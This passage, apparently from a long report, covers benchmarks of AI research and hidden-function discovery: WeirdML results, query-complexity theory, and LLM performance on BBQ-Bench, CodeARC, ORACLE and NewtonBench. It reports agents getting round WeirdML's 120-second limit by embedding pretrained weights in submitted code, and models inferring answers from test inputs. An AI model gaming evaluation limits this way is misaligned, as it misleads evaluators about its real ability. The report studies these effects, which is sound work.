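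In version 1, no model did significantly better than chance on the hard puzzles. A random arrangement puts one patch in nine (11.1%) in the right place, and the best average was 11.8%. Ihle thought the models had all missed the same idea. The training examples include the correct positions, so a program can reassemble the pictures, alter them as it would any other picture, then cut them up and shuffle them again. This turns 1,000 solved puzzles into many thousands.

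For example, the program can reassemble a photograph and flip it from left to right. The patch that was at the top left is now at the top right, and is mirrored. The program has the solution to the new puzzle because it made the puzzle. It could also enlarge the middle of the photograph before cutting it up, which puts the cuts in new places and creates new patch edges.

Flipping pictures is among the most common steps in image-classification tutorials, so the models could surely do it. But the tutorial code takes a whole picture, and these programs received only shuffled patches. If a program flips each patch in place and keeps the old answers, the network learns wrong positions. To flip the whole picture, the solver first has to work out that it can undo the shuffling, which the tutorials don't cover.

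Ihle also suggests measuring how smoothly the colours continue from one patch to the next. Nine patches can form 362,880 arrangements, each with only 12 internal borders. A program could penalise each border for mismatched pixels and choose the arrangement with the lowest total penalty. He doesn't know how high a score is possible, but after looking at a few of the pictures he expects a good method to do fairly well.

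### Predicting chess results and reading digits with few labels

In the chess task, a program gets the moves of 1,000 games between beginners and must determine who won each game or whether it was a draw. The moves are text in standard notation, and the games vary in length. The winner makes the last move in any game that ends in checkmate, so Ihle removed the last move from about half of the games to stop programs from just checking who moved last.

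The program has to turn the text into numbers that describe the game. Some are easy to get, such as how often each side captured a piece or gave check. But the notation "exd5" shows only that a pawn captured something on the square d5, not whether it took another pawn or a queen. To find out who is ahead, the program must replay the game and track the whole board.

White won about half the games, so always predicting a white win scores about 50%. The best run in version 1, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 74% with 20 hand-designed features. Ihle guessed that a program that tracked the board might reach 90%.

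The digits task has the most familiar method, but it provides only 26 labelled digits, fewer than three of each on average. A common approach is to train a rough classifier on those, use it to label the unlabelled digits it classifies with high confidence, and train again on the enlarged set. If the rough classifier confuses 4s with 9s, the second round trains on those mistakes. The unlabelled set also contains more of some digits than others, which can cause errors in methods that assume equal numbers.

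Even so, this task had by far the highest failure rate in version 1, because most models couldn't write the whole training procedure without a mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, averaging 80% and scoring above 90% in at least half of its runs.

| Public task | What defeats a stock program | Score from guessing | Best model's average in version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, easy | The points have no order | 20% | 98.0% |
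| Shapes, hard | Position, rotation and size also vary | 20% | 32.0% |
| Shuffled pictures, easy | The answer is an arrangement, not a label | 11% | 56.0% |
| Shuffled pictures, hard | A patch alone gives little clue to its place | 11% | 11.8% |
| Chess results | Games are text of varying length | 50% | 59.0% |
| Digits | There are only 26 labels | 10% | 80.3% |

Guessing on every task, and always predicting a white win in the chess task, would average about 20%, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 51% is less impressive than it sounds. Some models did worse than guessing because so many of their programs failed to run. Google's Gemma 2 27B, for example, averaged 5.3%, even though the prompt included a script that already wrote valid guesses.

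The ranking of the top two models also depended heavily on the digits task, the most conventional of the six. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 50.9% and o1-preview 48.8%, but o1-preview scored higher on the other five tasks. Without the digits task, o1-preview would have led by 51.4% to 45.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first because it was much better at carrying out a fairly standard recipe correctly, which is useful but not what the benchmark is mainly meant to test.

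### Does the model learn from its earlier submissions?

Scores rose substantially between the first submission and the fifth. Extra attempts could produce such a rise even if the model ignored the feedback. Suppose a model that ignores feedback writes a program with 90% accuracy one time in five, and otherwise writes one that crashes. Its average score for a single submission is 18%. With five independent submissions, it has a 67% chance of at least one success, so its best score averages about 60%.

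Ihle separated the two effects for three models that had each done more than 50 runs on every task. He took only their first submissions, written before any feedback, and calculated the average best result from five of them. He calls this *max@k*, by analogy with pass@k; here *k* is 5. He then compared it with the best of five successive submissions with feedback.

All three models did slightly better with feedback, but most of the improvement came from having more attempts. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gained the most from feedback. It is a *reasoning model*, which means it works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, also showed a larger relative improvement from the first submission to the fifth than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But they had too few runs for the stricter comparison, and Ihle warns against concluding much from one model.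 He expected the gap between feedback and independent attempts to widen as models improved.

This comparison used models from 2024 and would be worth repeating. A researcher who learns nothing from a failed experiment has to keep guessing, so the difference between the two curves may be a better indicator of research ability than the final score.

### Results on version 2

In mid-2025, the best model on version 2 scored between 55% and 60%. GPT-5.3 later reached 79.3%, according to Ihle, and GPT-5.5 reached 84.9%. Among the models of summer 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 91.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 91.9%, both at their highest effort setting, according to Ihle's results as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*. These scores are not directly comparable with the 51% from version 1, which covered fewer tasks and allowed more time.

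By mid-2025, progress on the public tasks was uneven. Ihle considered the easy shapes task basically solved, and the best models all did well on the digits. On the hard shapes task, the best result was almost 90%, but most models still did little better than chance. Chess scores had hardly improved since version 1. Ihle still thought a better approach could work, but he now suspected that 80% was very hard to beat.

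A year later, he found that Opus 5 scored "very well" on all 17 tasks and, across two effort settings, set new records on eight of them. It must therefore have scored far above chance on the hard shuffling task. Chess may still be a weak point, because an overall average of 91.8% could combine only 80% on chess with an average of 92.5% on the other tasks.

Later models may also have been trained on descriptions of the public tasks. Ihle's public web page about version 1 explains the trick for making new puzzles out of solved ones, so a model that uses it now may be repeating from memory what was an original idea in 2024. But this can't account for most of the improvement. Even with perfect scores on all six public tasks, a model would have to average over 87% on the undisclosed ones to reach 91.8%. Ihle doesn't publish those tasks, so others can't easily judge how novel they are.

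### What changes when the model can explore the data

In *Agentic WeirdML*, Ihle gave two models a coding harness and the same 17 tasks. The agents could examine the training data, train networks and test them on part of that data before using any of their five scored submissions. They had no internet access, and on each task they could use up to 20 million *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

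With the harness, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.9%, up from 76.4%. GPT-5.5, which had less room to improve, gained 3.3 points to reach 88.3%. The agents came close much more consistently to the best result any model had previously achieved on a task, though they rarely beat it. Those best results averaged 92.3%, less than five points above either agent's score.

This is good evidence that Opus 4.7 had often lost points through mistakes it could have caught, rather than because it lacked a suitable method. The experiment had only two runs per model and task, and it can't show whether looking at the data mattered more than the extra computing, since the agents had both. Each task cost about five times as much as before for Opus 4.7 and twice as much for GPT-5.5. The newer Opus 5 and Fable 5 have since scored higher than either agent without such help.

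Both agents also found a way around the 120-second limit. They trained a network in their own workspace, where they had much more time, and converted its weights into a long string of text. They put the string in the program they submitted, which only had to decode the network and make predictions. Opus 4.7 did this on five tasks and GPT-5.5 on four. Ihle let the results stand because the rules didn't forbid it and he wasn't sure that it had affected the scores much. GPT-5.5 set a record on one of these tasks, but it may have had a good method anyway. It set a record in both of its runs on that task, and Ihle reports the trick only for runs in which the agents submitted a file instead of pasting in their code.

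### How hard are the tasks for people?

Nobody has timed people on these tasks, so Ihle asked four language models to estimate how long a typical AI researcher, working without AI, would need to reach five different scores, from 25% to 95%, on each task. He used these estimates to calculate each tested model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. By this measure, the horizon grew from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

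The hours are very uncertain. The four models' estimates sometimes differed more than tenfold, and Ihle's own estimates for three tasks were three to eight times lower than theirs. He has more confidence in the trend, which is a doubling about every five months.

He also calculated separate horizons for GPT-5 at low, medium and high scores. The horizon was shorter for high scores, though all three should have been the same if human time were a good guide to difficulty for AI. When two goals would supposedly take a person equally long, GPT-5 was more likely to get a modest score on a laborious task than a near-perfect score on a quicker one.

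Ihle's explanation is that some of those hours go into writing routine code and others into finding the right idea, and that models have a huge advantage in writing routine code. A solver that knows many recipes would behave this way, although errors in the time estimates could also produce some of the pattern. The difference grew when Ihle adjusted the estimates to match his own.

### Using recent research as a source of new tasks

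Designers can also take unfamiliar tasks from recent research. *SciReplicate-Bench* (2025) has 100 tasks from 36 papers on language processing, all chosen from 2024 to reduce the chance that models had trained on the answers. The model receives the paper's description of an algorithm, the name and inputs of the function it must write, and the rest of the project's code. It then writes the function, and ten test cases check the output.

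The paper supplies the method, which may be new to the model. The difficulty is understanding the description and fitting the code into an unfamiliar project, where other files may hold details that the paper leaves out. In the hard shuffling task, by contrast, the model gets a plain description of the goal and has to come up with a method itself.

A model that improved on a paper's algorithm would probably fail the tests in *SciReplicate-Bench*, because its function would give different outputs. *WeirdML* instead scores programs on how well they predict, whatever method they use, so an inventive program and a well-tuned standard one can earn the same score.

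Tasks that are novel only because they are recent also stop being novel once models are trained on newer data. The papers' original code is public, and a model whose training data extend into 2025 may well have been trained on both the descriptions and the solutions. The undisclosed tasks in *WeirdML* don't lose their novelty on a particular date, but Ihle has to send the prompts to the companies' servers whenever he tests their models.

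## How many questions does it take to identify a hidden function?

Identifying a hidden function can take one query or billions, and sometimes no number of queries is enough. The number often depends less on the function's complexity than on what the solver may assume about it and how much each answer reveals. Most of the theory dates from the 1950s to the 1980s, and the limits it establishes apply to both people and language models.

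### Counting the candidates

A solver starts with a set of candidate functions, the hypothesis class *H*, and each answer removes the functions that would have given a different output. For example, one function in BBQ-Bench returns 1 for numbers above 58 and 0 for the rest. Suppose the solver knows that the function returns 1 above some whole-number threshold from 0 to 127 and 0 otherwise, which gives 128 candidates. It queries 64 and gets 1, so the threshold is below 64. It queries 32, 48 and 56 and gets 0 each time, which leaves thresholds from 56 to 63. Three more queries, at 60, 58 and 59, return 1, 0 and 1, leaving only 58.

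That took seven queries, and no strategy can guarantee success with six. Six yes/no answers can come out in only 2⁶ = 64 ways, so some of the 128 candidates would produce exactly the same answers, and the solver couldn't tell them apart. In general, if each answer can take *r* values, a solver that must always succeed needs at least

$$q \ge \log_r |H|$$

queries, or log₂|*H*| when the answers are yes or no.

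Even without an upper limit on the threshold, the solver can query 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until the output changes, then halve the remaining range. This would find a threshold of 58 in 12 queries. But both methods rely on the function switching only once. If any pattern of 0s and 1s over 128 inputs were possible, there would be 2¹²⁸ candidates, and the solver would have to query every input.

Wu and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro started halving the range after concluding that the outputs never went back down. The outputs it had seen supported that conclusion but couldn't prove it, because a function that also returned 0 at 7,341 would almost certainly have given the same outputs for the inputs already tried.

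### One query or three

Another function in BBQ-Bench is

$$f(a,b,c) = 3a - 10b + 5c$$

Suppose the solver knows that the function multiplies each of three inputs by a fixed coefficient and adds the results, but doesn't know the coefficients. It can query (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the answers, 3, −10 and 5, are the coefficients. If the coefficients can be any numbers, the solver needs at least three queries, because each answer gives one equation, and two equations with three unknowns leave infinitely many solutions.

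If the solver knows that the coefficients are whole numbers smaller than 500 in size, one query is enough:

$$f(1,\ 1000,\ 1000000) = 3 - 10000 + 5000000 = 4990003$$

The last three digits, 003, give the first coefficient, 3. Subtracting 3 and dividing by 1,000 leaves 4,990, which ends in 990. The coefficients are smaller than 500, so 990 must mean 10 short of the next thousand, and the second coefficient is −10. Adding back the 10 and dividing by 1,000 again gives the third coefficient, 5.

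There are 999³ (about 997 million) such functions, so a solver that got only yes/no answers would need at least 30 queries. Here, one query can be enough to tell them all apart because its answer can be any of about a billion numbers.

Gemini 3 Pro identified this function in three queries, which Wu and colleagues describe as the minimum for a function of this form. That is right only if the coefficients are unrestricted. Likewise, the four queries it used for 6*x*³ − 9*x*² + 2*x* + 3 are the minimum only under that condition. If the solver knows that the coefficients are whole numbers smaller than 500 in absolute value, the single query *x* = 1000 returns 5,991,002,003, from which the solver can work out all four coefficients.

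Three queries also can't confirm that the function has this form. Adding the product *abc* would change none of the answers at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The number of queries grows quickly as the solver assumes less:

| What the solver may assume about *f*(*a*, *b*, *c*) | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Multiples of *a*, *b* and *c* added together, with whole coefficients smaller than 500 | 1 |
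| The same form, with any coefficients | 3 |
| The same form plus an unknown constant | 4 |
| Any formula with squares and products of pairs as well | 10 |
| Nothing, but the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 20 | 8,000 |
| Nothing, and the inputs can be any whole numbers | No finite number is enough |

A designer who reports how many queries a solver used should also report what the solver was allowed to assume about the function. Otherwise, a low count may mean that the solver made a lucky guess about the sort of function people put in benchmarks.

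The designer can also block shortcuts by restricting the inputs. If *a*, *b* and *c* must be whole numbers from −10 to 10, the output of a function with coefficients smaller than 500 can take at most 29,941 values. Two answers can then distinguish at most 29,941² functions, or about 896 million. There are 997 million candidates, so even a solver that knows the limit on the coefficients needs three queries.

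### A function with one secret input

The counting bound can be far lower than the number of queries a solver needs. For example, a function might return 1 for one secret string of eight lower-case letters and 0 for everything else. There are 26⁸ possible secrets, about 209 billion, so the bound is 38 queries. In the worst case, the solver needs 208,827,064,575 queries, one fewer than the number of possible secrets.

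If a hidden function returns 1 for a single secret string and 0 for every other, a solver may need *kⁿ* − 1 queries to identify it, where *n* is the string's length and *k* is the size of the alphabet. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) proves this for strings of 0s and 1s by imagining an opponent who hasn't yet chosen the secret. The opponent answers 0 to every guess as long as at least two possible strings remain. Each answer is consistent with every remaining string and rules out only the one just tried. The same argument works for any alphabet. If the designer picks the secret at random, the solver will need about half as many queries on average.

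This function is easy to describe and takes one line to write, but it is nearly impossible to identify because almost every query returns the same answer. If it instead returned the number of letters in the right place, the solver could change one letter at a time and check the count, and about 200 queries would always be enough to find the right string among the same 209 billion candidates.

Benchmarks can have a milder form of the problem. One function in BBQ-Bench returns 1 if its three inputs form a Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5. Only 12 of the 8,000 ways to choose three numbers from 1 to 20 satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*², so a solver could easily make a hundred random queries and get only 0s. Wu and colleagues gave the solver some initial sample inputs and outputs when positive cases were rare. An undocumented feature of a program can also respond to only a few inputs, but its users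 usually don't get samples.

### Moore's machines

So far, the same input has always produced the same output. Many systems have memory, so their output also depends on earlier inputs. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied such systems as machines with a finite number of internal *states*. Each input moves the machine from one state to another, and the experimenter sees the outputs but not the states.

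Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have given the same results but behaves differently in some longer experiment. Suppose a machine has one button and has shown 0 after each of the first 1,000 presses. It may show 0 forever, or it may count presses and show 1 on the 1,001st. One more press would settle that question, but if the machine shows 0 again, it might still show 1 on the 1,002nd.

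A counter like this needs more than 1,000 states, so a low enough limit on the number of states rules it out. If two machines with at most *n* states each behave differently, some sequence of fewer than 2*n* inputs will make their outputs differ. An experimenter who can restart a two-button machine and knows it has at most ten states can identify its behaviour by trying every sequence of up to 19 presses, about a million in all. But the experimenter has to know the limit beforehand, because the machine's outputs can't establish it.

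### Gold's identification in the limit

Even if no finite experiment can identify a function with certainty, a solver might still reach the right answer without ever being sure of it. In 1967, E. Mark Gold made this idea precise and called it *identification in the limit*. His learner sees an endless sequence of examples and makes a new guess after each. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes, even if it doesn't know when it has reached that point.

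In this theory, a language is a set of strings. Gold first considered learners that see only strings in the language, much as a child hears mostly correct sentences. Suppose the language is either all strings made of the letter *a*, or only those up to some maximum length. The learner sees *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and so on. If it ever settles on "all of them", it will be wrong if the longest string it has seen is in fact the maximum. If it always guesses that the longest string so far is the maximum, it will keep changing its guess forever when there is no maximum.

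*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) calls Gold's results "drastically negative" because they rule out identification for essentially every interesting collection that contains an infinite language. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) contrasts Gold's problem with a weaker one, in which the learner only has to end up producing valid strings that it hasn't seen. This is possible for every countable collection of languages, meaning any collection that could be written as a list, even an endless one. A solver that gives correct new examples of a rule therefore may not have identified the rule.

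Someone querying a hidden function is better off than Gold's child, because a 0 is as informative as a 1. With both kinds of example, the learner can list the candidates and always guess the first one that fits every example so far. Examples will eventually rule out every wrong candidate ahead of the right one, and from then on the learner's guess is right.

To identify a hidden function by testing candidate programs, a learner has to be able to run them. Some programs never finish, and there is no general way to distinguish those from slow ones. This is why no method can identify every computable function in the limit. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) describes work by Papazov and Flammarion (2025), who found that learners can identify more functions if they also get information about the computation, such as a bound on its running time. With a time limit, the learner can reject any candidate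 that takes too long.

### Angluin's teacher

Gold's learner may take arbitrarily long to settle. In 1987 Dana Angluin showed that a learner can do much better if it can ask two kinds of question. She applied this to *finite automata*, machines like Moore's that read a string one letter at a time and accept or reject it.

The first kind of question, an ordinary query, asks whether the machine accepts a particular string. For the second, the learner describes a complete machine and asks a teacher whether it is right. If it isn't, the teacher supplies a *counterexample*, a string that one machine accepts and the other rejects.

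Suppose the hidden machine reads strings of *a*'s and *b*'s and accepts those in which the number of *a*'s is a multiple of three, including zero. The learner finds that the machine accepts the empty string and rejects *a*, so these must lead to different states. The machine also rejects *aa*, which so far looks the same as *a*. Adding a *b* never seems to change the result. The learner proposes a two-state machine that accepts only strings without *a*'s.

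The teacher replies with *aaa*, which the hidden machine accepts. The strings *a* and *aa* must therefore lead to different states, because adding another *a* gives *aa*, which is rejected, and *aaa*, which is accepted. The learner adds a third state. It also finds that *aaa* behaves like the empty string, so its new machine, which is correct, returns to the first state after three *a*'s.

Each counterexample reveals at least one state the learner had missed, so a hidden machine with *n* states requires at most *n* proposals. As Angluin explains in the 1988 paper, the method's running time is polynomial in *n* and the length of the longest counterexample, so it grows like a fixed power of those numbers rather than exponentially. Finite automata recognise exactly the *regular languages*, which Gold's learner can't identify from positive examples alone.

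The method depends on the counterexamples. A machine with ten states can recognise a single secret string of eight letters. If the learner first proposes a machine that rejects everything, the only possible counterexample is the secret itself, so the teacher must reveal it. Angluin proves that if the teacher says only "right" or "wrong", the learner has to try the strings one by one.

### Why tests cannot prove two programs equal

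Most hidden-function tasks have no equivalent of Angluin's teacher. The usual substitute, built into some benchmarks, is to run the solver's program and the hidden one on many inputs and compare the outputs. Any difference is a counterexample, but matching outputs don't prove that the programs agree on untested inputs.

For any finite set of tests, it is easy to construct a different function that passes them all. If the tests are *x* = 1, 2 and 3, then

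$$x^2 \quad\text{and}\quad x^2 + (x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

give the same outputs, because the extra part is zero each time. At *x* = 4 they give 16 and 22. A fourth test would separate these two, but then another factor, (*x* − 4), produces a new rival.

Reading both programs doesn't solve the problem in general either. For any computation *C*, we can write a program that runs *C* for *x* steps and returns 1 if it has finished and 0 if it hasn't. If *C* never finishes, this program is equal to one that always returns 0; otherwise, it isn't. A method that could decide whether any two programs are equal could therefore decide whether any computation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Equality can be decided for some restricted classes of programs. For example, two polynomials in *x* of degree three or less are identical if they agree at four different points, but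 the examiner has to know that both are of this kind.

Angluin suggests settling for an answer that is probably approximately correct. If a program is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, it passes *m* randomly chosen tests with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, but only a 0.7% chance of passing 500. The learner needs more tests for each successive program it proposes, because each proposal is another chance for a wrong program to pass.

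The hardest problems can become trivial if an approximately correct answer is enough. A program that always returns 0 disagrees with the secret-string function on only one input in 209 billion, so it will pass any reasonable number of random tests. Whether this counts as success depends on how important the secret string is, and in a password check it is the only input that matters.

### Preferring simple rules

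The functions *x*² and *x*² + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) give the same outputs at 1, 2 and 3, but people who see only those outputs rarely consider the second function, because *x*² is simpler. Without some preference of this kind, nobody could use a finite number of queries to infer a hidden function's outputs for other inputs, though the simplest rule that fits may be wrong.

One of the BBQ-Bench functions starts with three 1s, then computes each value by doubling the value two places back, adding the previous value and keeping only the last two digits. A solver that queries 1 to 9 in order will get 1, 1, 1, 3, 5, 11, 21, 43 and 85. A simpler rule that keeps all the digits fits these nine answers but fails at the tenth, where it gives 171 and the hidden function returns 71. A solver that stopped after nine queries could therefore settle on the wrong rule without making a reasoning error.

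*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) analyses such preferences with probabilities. The solver gives every program a *prior*, the probability it assigns before receiving any answers to its queries. It treats programs as the same if they agree on a fixed sample of inputs, and takes its queries from that sample. Each answer eliminates the programs that contradict it, and the solver stops when one group of matching programs has more than half of the remaining probability.

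If the right group has prior probability *p*, no greater than one half, and every answer is guaranteed to provide at least γ bits of information, the number of queries is at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\gamma}\log_2\frac{1}{2p} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. An answer provides at least one bit if the solver thought it no more than 50% likely. At one bit per answer, a function to which the solver gave a chance of one in a thousand takes at most 9 queries, and one with a chance of one in a billion takes at most 29. With a secret string, the solver expects a 0 almost every time, so γ is close to zero and the bound is enormous.

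Chan and Cotterell also show that this method returns a wrong answer if and only if some group with a higher prior than the correct one fits every query made. Suppose the solver in the previous example has a sample that runs from 1 to 20 and gives the simpler rule a higher prior. If it queries only 1 to 9, it will return the simpler rule, although a query at 10 would have eliminated it. Choosing the simplest rule therefore works only if the hidden function is simpler than any other function that still matches the queries, which is an assumption about how the designer chose it.

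A weaker guarantee doesn't depend on that assumption. If the solver fixes its priors in advance and then finds a program that agrees with the hidden function on 1,000 random inputs, Chan and Cotterell's formula limits how often that program is likely to be wrong. For a program with a prior of one in a thousand, the formula gives 95% confidence that it is wrong on at most about 1% of inputs. For a prior of one in a million, the limit is about 1.7%. The limit is lower for programs with high priors because priors add up to at most 1, so few programs can have high ones, and it is less likely that one of those few fits by accident. The guarantee covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the 1,000, so the program may still be wrong on a special case that this sampling almost never produces.

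How simple a rule is also depends on the language the solver writes it in. Checking whether a string reads the same backwards takes a few characters in Python, which has a short way to reverse a string, and many more in a language where the programmer must compare letters one at a time. Chan and Cotterell use a language model's probabilities as the prior, so a program that resembles common code may start with a much higher probability than a shorter but more unusual one.

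## How well do language models work out hidden functions?

Leading models can now work out most short hidden functions, such as a simple rule about the letters in a string. They do much worse when the function is part of a larger system that they can observe only indirectly. Their failures often come from settling on a wrong rule early and then choosing queries that can't expose the mistake. Most published results are for models released in 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do.

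### Small rules about numbers and strings

Ten of the functions in BBQ-Bench take numbers and ten take strings. In each round, the solver sends a batch of queries, sees the outputs and writes its ideas on a scratchpad of at most 300 words. It then predicts the function's outputs for a set of test inputs. It solves the task if every prediction is right. Otherwise, it starts another round, keeping only the scratchpad and the past queries. It gets up to 20 rounds for a string function and 30 for a numerical one.

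Wu and colleagues tested ten models, the newest from late 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, solving 92.5% of the tasks (74 out of 80 over four trials). It needed half as many queries as the second-best model to reach 60%.

Twelve first-year MIT students tried the same 20 functions. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did better than the students, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than them. The comparison isn't quite fair to the students, because they had to state the rule in words. The models saw the test inputs instead, and some used those inputs as clues.

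For example, one function returns 1 if a string contains "ab" and 0 otherwise. GPT-5.1 had the outputs for "pabee" (1) and "jav" (0), and its leading hypothesis was about repeated letters. It switched to the right rule after it saw the test inputs, many of which contained "ab". Only about 0.6% of random five-letter strings contain "ab", so the model could infer that somebody had put it there on purpose.

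To counter this, designers could include other pairs of letters just as often, as decoys. Choosing test strings at random wouldn't work, because a solver that always answered 0 would almost always be right. Wu and colleagues suggest having the solver submit a program or a written explanation, so it never needs to see the test inputs. They found many other cases of this kind of backward reasoning, so some of the models' scores are probably too high.

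### Functions from programming exercises

In *CodeARC*, the solver submits a program. Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) took 1,114 Python functions, each 2 to 74 lines long, from HumanEval and two similar collections and removed the descriptions. The solver starts with ten examples of inputs and outputs and can choose up to 20 more.

The solver can submit up to two programs. Each time, testing software searches for an input on which the program and the hidden function differ. If the first program fails, the solver gets that input with both outputs, much like a counterexample from Angluin's teacher, and can try again. The software chooses inputs based on the submitted program, so it can look for that program's particular mistakes, which a fixed set of tests can't do.

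OpenAI's o3-mini solved 52.7% of the functions, the most of any of the 18 models. It looked at only 16.0 examples on average, including the ten it was given. If it had used all 30 whenever it failed, the average would have been above 19, so it must have stopped early on many functions that it got wrong. Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest model, looked at 29.3 examples on average but solved only 4.8% of the functions.

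Those scores are for a version in which every function has the same uninformative name. When the models could see the original names, such as "is_palindrome", o3-mini's score rose to 59.5% and GPT-4o's from 28.7% to 37.8%. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) also varies how much the solver knows beforehand, in simulated physics experiments.

CodeARC hides the names of its functions, but they come from public exercises, some of which models can write out from memory. Ten examples may be enough for a model to recognise a function. The benchmark therefore partly tests whether a model can identify functions it already knows. This skill is useful in reverse engineering, since most real programs contain plenty of familiar functions, but a high score wouldn't show that a model can discover an unfamiliar rule.

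### Circuits, ciphers and other boxes

*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on ORACLE, a more varied collection of 96 black boxes. These are of six kinds: algorithms, logic circuits, mechanical systems, ciphers, puzzles and opponents in games. A model usually gets 10 or 20 turns to explore each box.

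In the circuit tasks, the solver chooses a row of 0s and 1s as input, and the box returns the output of every gate. The circuits use three types of gate. An AND gate gives 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The solver knows how many inputs there are but not how they are connected.

Suppose there are five inputs and five gates, connected in a chain:

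- Gate 1 is input 1 AND input 2.
- Gate 2 is gate 1 OR input 3.
- Gate 3 is NOT gate 2.
- Gate 4 is gate 3 AND input 4.
- Gate 5 is gate 4 OR input 5.

A careful solver could work this out in eight turns:

| Inputs | Gate outputs | What the solver learns |
|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 00100 | Gate 3 is on when every input is off |
| 10000 | 00100 | Input 1 does nothing on its own |
| 01000 | 00100 | Neither does input 2 |
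| 11000 | 11000 | Together they turn on gate 1, so it is an AND gate |
| 00100 | 01000 | Input 3 turns on gate 2 without gate 1, so gate 2 is an OR gate; gate 3 is again its opposite |
| 00010 | 00111 | Input 4 turns on gate 4, and gate 5 follows |
| 00110 | 01000 | Input 4 does nothing when gate 3 is off, so gate 4 is an AND gate |
| 00001 | 00101 | Input 5 turns on gate 5 without gate 4, so gate 5 is an OR gate |

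The solver must then predict all five outputs for inputs it hasn't tried. For 11011, the answer is 11001. After each prediction it finds out whether it was right, so it can keep learning during the test.

The plan in the table is to change one input at a time, then pick combinations that distinguish between the remaining explanations. Yin and colleagues found that models are generally bad at this sort of planning. They don't explore efficiently or adapt their queries well to the results they have seen.

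OpenAI's o3 ranked first on five of the six kinds of box with 10 turns, and on four with 20. It scored over 70% on most of the easy boxes and about 40% on most of the hard ones. The easy boxes cover familiar material such as bubble sort, a sorting method taught in introductory courses, so memory probably helped here too. The kinds of box also test different skills. In the games, for example, the solver has to work out its opponent's strategy and then beat it.

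### Altered laws of nature

Memorization is an even bigger problem with the laws of physics. A model given two masses, a distance and a force can recall Newton's law of gravity without using any data. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on the Feynman set, 100 textbook physics equations that researchers have long used to test equation-finding methods. The model's error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, which suggests that it was recalling the equations rather than searching for them.

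They made two sets of harder problems. For the first, they rearranged the familiar equations to solve for a different quantity. Newton's law, for instance, normally gives the force between two masses,

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

but the solver might have to find the equation for the distance *r*:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{G m_1 m_2}{F}}$$

For the second set, they added invented terms to known equations in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. The solver gets a description of the variables and a table of data, and can't make queries of its own.

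The best system found 31.5% of the 111 rearranged equations and 28.1% of the 128 invented ones. GPT-4o-mini found 7.2% of the rearranged equations without seeing any data, so rearranging didn't completely prevent recall. Without data, it found none of the invented equations in three of the four subjects. The only other models tested were GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B, so these scores are very weak evidence of what models can do now.

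Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, changed physical laws. For example, they might make a force fall with the cube of the distance instead of the square. They derived 108 altered laws from 12 real ones and put each into three settings, which gives 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the solver chooses the inputs to the law and sees its output. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system, so the solver might see only how objects move and have to work out the force using other equations it is given. An answer counts as correct if the formula has the right form, whatever its constants.

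GPT-5 scored 75.9% overall. When it could query the laws directly, it found 87.5% of the most heavily altered ones, compared with 90.3% of the easy ones. It found only 40.3% of the most heavily altered laws when they were inside the most complicated systems, so for this model a strange formula was much less of an obstacle than having to observe it indirectly. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini fell from 52.8% to 2.8% on the most heavily altered laws between the same two settings.

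Small measurement errors also cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy, by 12–16% with noise at a level of 0.0001. As the noise increased further, the model found fewer of the correct formulas, but its predictions stayed about as accurate because its wrong formulas fitted the data nearly as well as the right one. This might be good enough for an engineer who only needs the predictions, but not for anyone who wants to understand the system or use the formula far outside the range of the data.

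*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticises benchmarks of this type for mostly changing parameters in known laws and telling the solver which variables matter. A solver that remembers the real law can try small changes to it, so it only has to search a small set of hypotheses that includes the answer. Scientists often have no such starting point. In *DiscoverPhysics*, the agent places particles in worlds with unusual forces and watches them move, with some noise in the measurements. It has to predict how new particles will move and explain the law.

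Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, tested three smaller models on these worlds. Using a simple harness, Gemini-3.7-Flash passed 6.1% of the tasks in one attempt, and the other two passed none. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes a related set of scenes, most of which change one law of ordinary physics. One scene changes no laws but contains a decorative tile, which could reveal whether a solver reports strange laws that don't exist.

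### Settling on a false rule

One of the string functions in BBQ-Bench ranks a string's letters alphabetically and moves each forward through the alphabet by its rank. In "cab", the *a* ranks first and moves one place to *b*, the *b* moves two places to *d*, and the *c* moves three places to *f*. The output is "fbd".

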